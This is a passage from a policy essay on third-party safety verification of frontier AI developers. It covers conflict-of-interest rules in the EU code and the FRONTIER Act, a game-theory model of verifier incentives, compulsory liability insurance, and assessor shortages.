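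The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers may sign to help show that they comply with EU law, defines independence. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* notes that the code requires outside evaluators in some circumstances. These evaluators must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and must reach their conclusions free from its control. California's SB 813 uses very similar words but leaves out "financial". Even the European definition doesn't clearly forbid side sales, since an evaluator could sell a developer a few licences without depending on the money.

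### Regulatory markets and vigilant incentives

Supporters of IVOs think competition can make up for some of these gaps. Hadfield and Clark, in *Regulatory Markets*, are the best-known advocates of having governments set safety targets and require developers to buy oversight from licensed private regulators. (Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic.) They and others argue that governments understand frontier models less well than developers do, and that fixed rules soon become outdated. Competing verifiers could keep improving their methods. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes IVO laws, wants a market of verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes".

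However, competition made some California garages more lenient, so the result depends on what verifiers gain by being careful. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models this with game theory. In its main example, careful checking costs a verifier 1 unit and catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, while careless checking costs nothing and catches no one. Companies see how careful their verifier is before they decide how safe to be.

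The government can offer a reward of 1.2. It could pay this as a bounty for catching an unsafe company, or it could pay every verifier and take the money back from any that let an unsafe company through. Bova and colleagues call the second scheme vigilant incentives. The table shows what a verifier earns after its costs.

| How companies behave | Bounty, careful | Bounty, careless | Vigilant, careful | Vigilant, careless |
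|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Safe only if the verifier is careful | −1 | 0 | **0.2** | 0 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

Bounties fail because careful checking deters the unsafe behaviour that earns verifiers the bounty. Verifiers therefore stop checking carefully, and companies become unsafe again. With vigilant incentives, careful checking is profitable when it would change how companies behave, as in the middle row. It isn't profitable when companies would be unsafe regardless, because the verifier then keeps the reward only if it catches both of the model's competing companies, which happens 36% of the time.

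The government has to discover what the verifiers missed, and in the model it always does. If it discovered only half of the misses, a careless verifier in the middle row would earn 0.6 on average, more than the 0.2 from being careful, and the reward would have to be above 2 for careful work to pay. Side sales cause a similar problem. If being lenient with a developer also won the verifier a tools contract with a profit of 0.3, the original reward would be too small even if the government discovered every miss.

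Bova and colleagues find that larger rewards and better detection can also lead companies to slow down when the danger is too small to justify it. In their comparison, regulatory markets still balance safety against these unnecessary delays better than direct government regulation does. But the result partly depends on how they model the two systems, and verifiers in their model don't compete for companies by being lenient.

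The FRONTIER Act would put something like vigilant incentives into law. The Commerce Department would have to revoke an IVO's licence if the models it verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless the IVO showed that it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. This would give an IVO good reason to look hard for problems, but also to protect itself by listing every problem it could think of.

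Losing a licence costs an IVO its future profits, including what developers would have paid it. This threat is therefore strongest for a successful IVO, but that IVO may also be the most eager to keep its customers. A careless IVO could keep its licence for years if the fault it missed in a model is well hidden.

### Insurers as checkers

AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that the main flaw in these plans is letting developers select and pay their certifiers, and proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimated a model's danger would have to pay claims from its own money. By contrast, the FRONTIER Act would protect IVOs from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, with an exception for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

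The proposal would also change who hires the evaluators. An insurer that pays for a test wants an accurate result, because it needs to know what to charge. A developer would still choose its insurer and could look for a lenient one, but an insurer that won customers by charging too little would eventually lose money.

Compulsory insurance can be a powerful restriction. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* gives the example of oil tankers, which need liability insurance to dock at nearly all major oil ports. In 2012 the United States and its European allies stopped most of the world's tankers from carrying Iranian crude by cutting off access to this insurance. If AI developers needed insurance before a release, insurers could stop the release by refusing to cover it.

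Insurers might refuse to cover any developer, though. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could cause damage too large to insure, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. A law requiring full cover could therefore amount to a ban on frontier AI. Some people would welcome a ban, but the essay proposes a different policy.

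A law could require limited cover instead, but then the insurer has little reason to care about the worst disasters. Suppose a developer has $10 billion of insurance, and its model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $500 billion in damage. A safeguard that halved the chance would prevent an average of $250 million in damage a year but save the insurer only $5 million, so the insurer wouldn't offer a discount of more than about that much.

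A rich developer may have more at stake than its insurer. Anthropic had about $112 billion in cash at the end of June 2026. If a court could make it pay all of that on top of the insured $10 billion, the same safeguard would save it about $56 million a year on average. Limited insurance would do more to influence developers with few assets, or to prevent accidents small enough for the policy to cover. Even then, insurers pay only when someone is legally liable, which can be hard to establish for harm caused by AI.

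Developers could share larger losses, as American nuclear operators do. Each operator must buy private insurance, and all of them contribute, up to a legal limit, if an accident costs more than that insurance covers. A similar pool for AI could give developers a reason to care about their competitors' safety. In an earlier example, a rival's careless release brought a developer $100 million in extra sales of cyber defences. If that developer had to pay 20% of the pool's losses, it would lose more than it gained once the release added over $500 million in expected claims. The figures treat sales as profit, so the true threshold would be lower.

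Insurers have their own commercial interest in such rules. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI systems, helps fund AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). The academic study *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) lists a contact address at the insurer but states that the insurer didn't fund the research. An insurer that profits from compulsory insurance may still judge risk more carefully than a certifier that can't lose much money by being wrong.

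### When few people can do the checking

A shortage of qualified checkers makes strict separation harder. A Fortune (2026) article supporting the FRONTIER Act says that most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the developers. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* describes outside firms that test AI systems, provide experts or build testing software, and says that many do all three.

An independent assessor may report fewer serious flaws than one with a conflict of interest if it is less skilled at finding them. Suppose an experienced assessor that sells tools to a developer finds 60% of serious flaws and reports 80% of those, or 48% of the total. An independent newcomer that reports everything it finds, but finds only 30%, would report fewer. Replacing the experienced assessor would make sense only if the newcomer could find at least 48%, or if the public badly needed to trust the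 report.

The breadth of the rule also affects how many assessors remain. In a hypothetical case, six organisations can assess frontier models, and each sells tools to one of three developers. A rule like section 201 would stop each assessor from checking its own customer, but every developer would still have several to choose from. A rule that required independence from the whole AI industry would disqualify all six until they stopped selling tools. If regulators read the FRONTIER Act's phrase "independence from the artificial intelligence industry" that strictly, they could exclude many of the people who know the subject best.

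The bill allows for a shortage of IVOs. Developers would have a year to hire one after the government licensed the first IVO with room for a client. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on the number of IVOs and their independence. An IVO could also hire specialists for part of an assessment, but they would have to meet the same conflict rules, so a specialist with a disqualifying tools business couldn't avoid the rules by working as a subcontractor.

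The European code makes a different compromise by letting a developer go ahead without an independent evaluator if it looked early enough and still couldn't find a qualified one. This avoids delaying a model over a shortage the developer didn't cause, but it could also tempt a developer to set terms that few evaluators would accept.

### Few of these rules reach developers' own products

Nearly all the rules in this section govern checkers, and few cover a developer's own sale of safety tools. None of the AI laws would stop OpenAI from selling tests for its own agents, or Anthropic from selling scans that become more valuable as attackers' models improve. An IVO might tell one of the largest developers to add a safeguard, but the FRONTIER Act has no rule on whether the developer may charge customers extra for it.

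Under the bill, an IVO that a developer bought would almost certainly no longer be independent of the AI industry, so it would lose its licence. The developer would still get the IVO's staff and software, but couldn't present its reports as independent certification. This wouldn't affect a tool maker that had never held an IVO licence, such as Promptfoo.

Requiring developers to include certain protections by default is the remedy that most directly affects their products. Microsoft's decision to stop charging extra for some of its security logs suggests that this can work when a protection already exists and costs little to provide.

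It can also make some customers worse off. In the earlier example of an email service, 10 large customers valued the service with its log at 100 and 30 small ones valued it at 55. If the seller had to include the log for everyone, it would charge 55 and keep all 40 customers. But with 40 large customers instead of 10, it would earn 3,850 by charging 55 and 4,000 by charging 100, so it would charge 100 and the small customers would get no service.

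Many AI protections also cost the seller money each time they run. A monitor that reads everything an agent does uses computing power, so including it by default would raise the price even for customers whose agents do nothing dangerous. Free filters from developers could drive independent vendors out of business too, leaving fewer companies able to notice when a developer's filter doesn't work. A regulator could reduce that risk by requiring developers to let customers replace the built-in filter with another company's.
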